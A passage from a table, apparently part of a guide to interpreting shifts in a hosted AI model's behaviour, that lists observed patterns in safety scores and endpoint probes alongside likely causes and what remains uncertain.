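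| Safety changed at all hours, while capability and endpoint probes stayed steady | A separate filter | Whether a small, targeted change to the weights caused it instead |
| One host of an open-weight model changed, while other hosts and a local copy did not | That host's serving stack | Whether the host changed its hardware, precision or filters |
| A product changed, while the API with the same settings did not | The product's prompt, defaults or code | Which one, unless the company explains |
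| Endpoint probes changed, but the safety score did not | New hardware or software, or a minor model update | Whether safety changed by less than the panel can detect |
| The score returned to normal before the tests began | A short fault or chance | Almost everything, unless the provider publishes an account |
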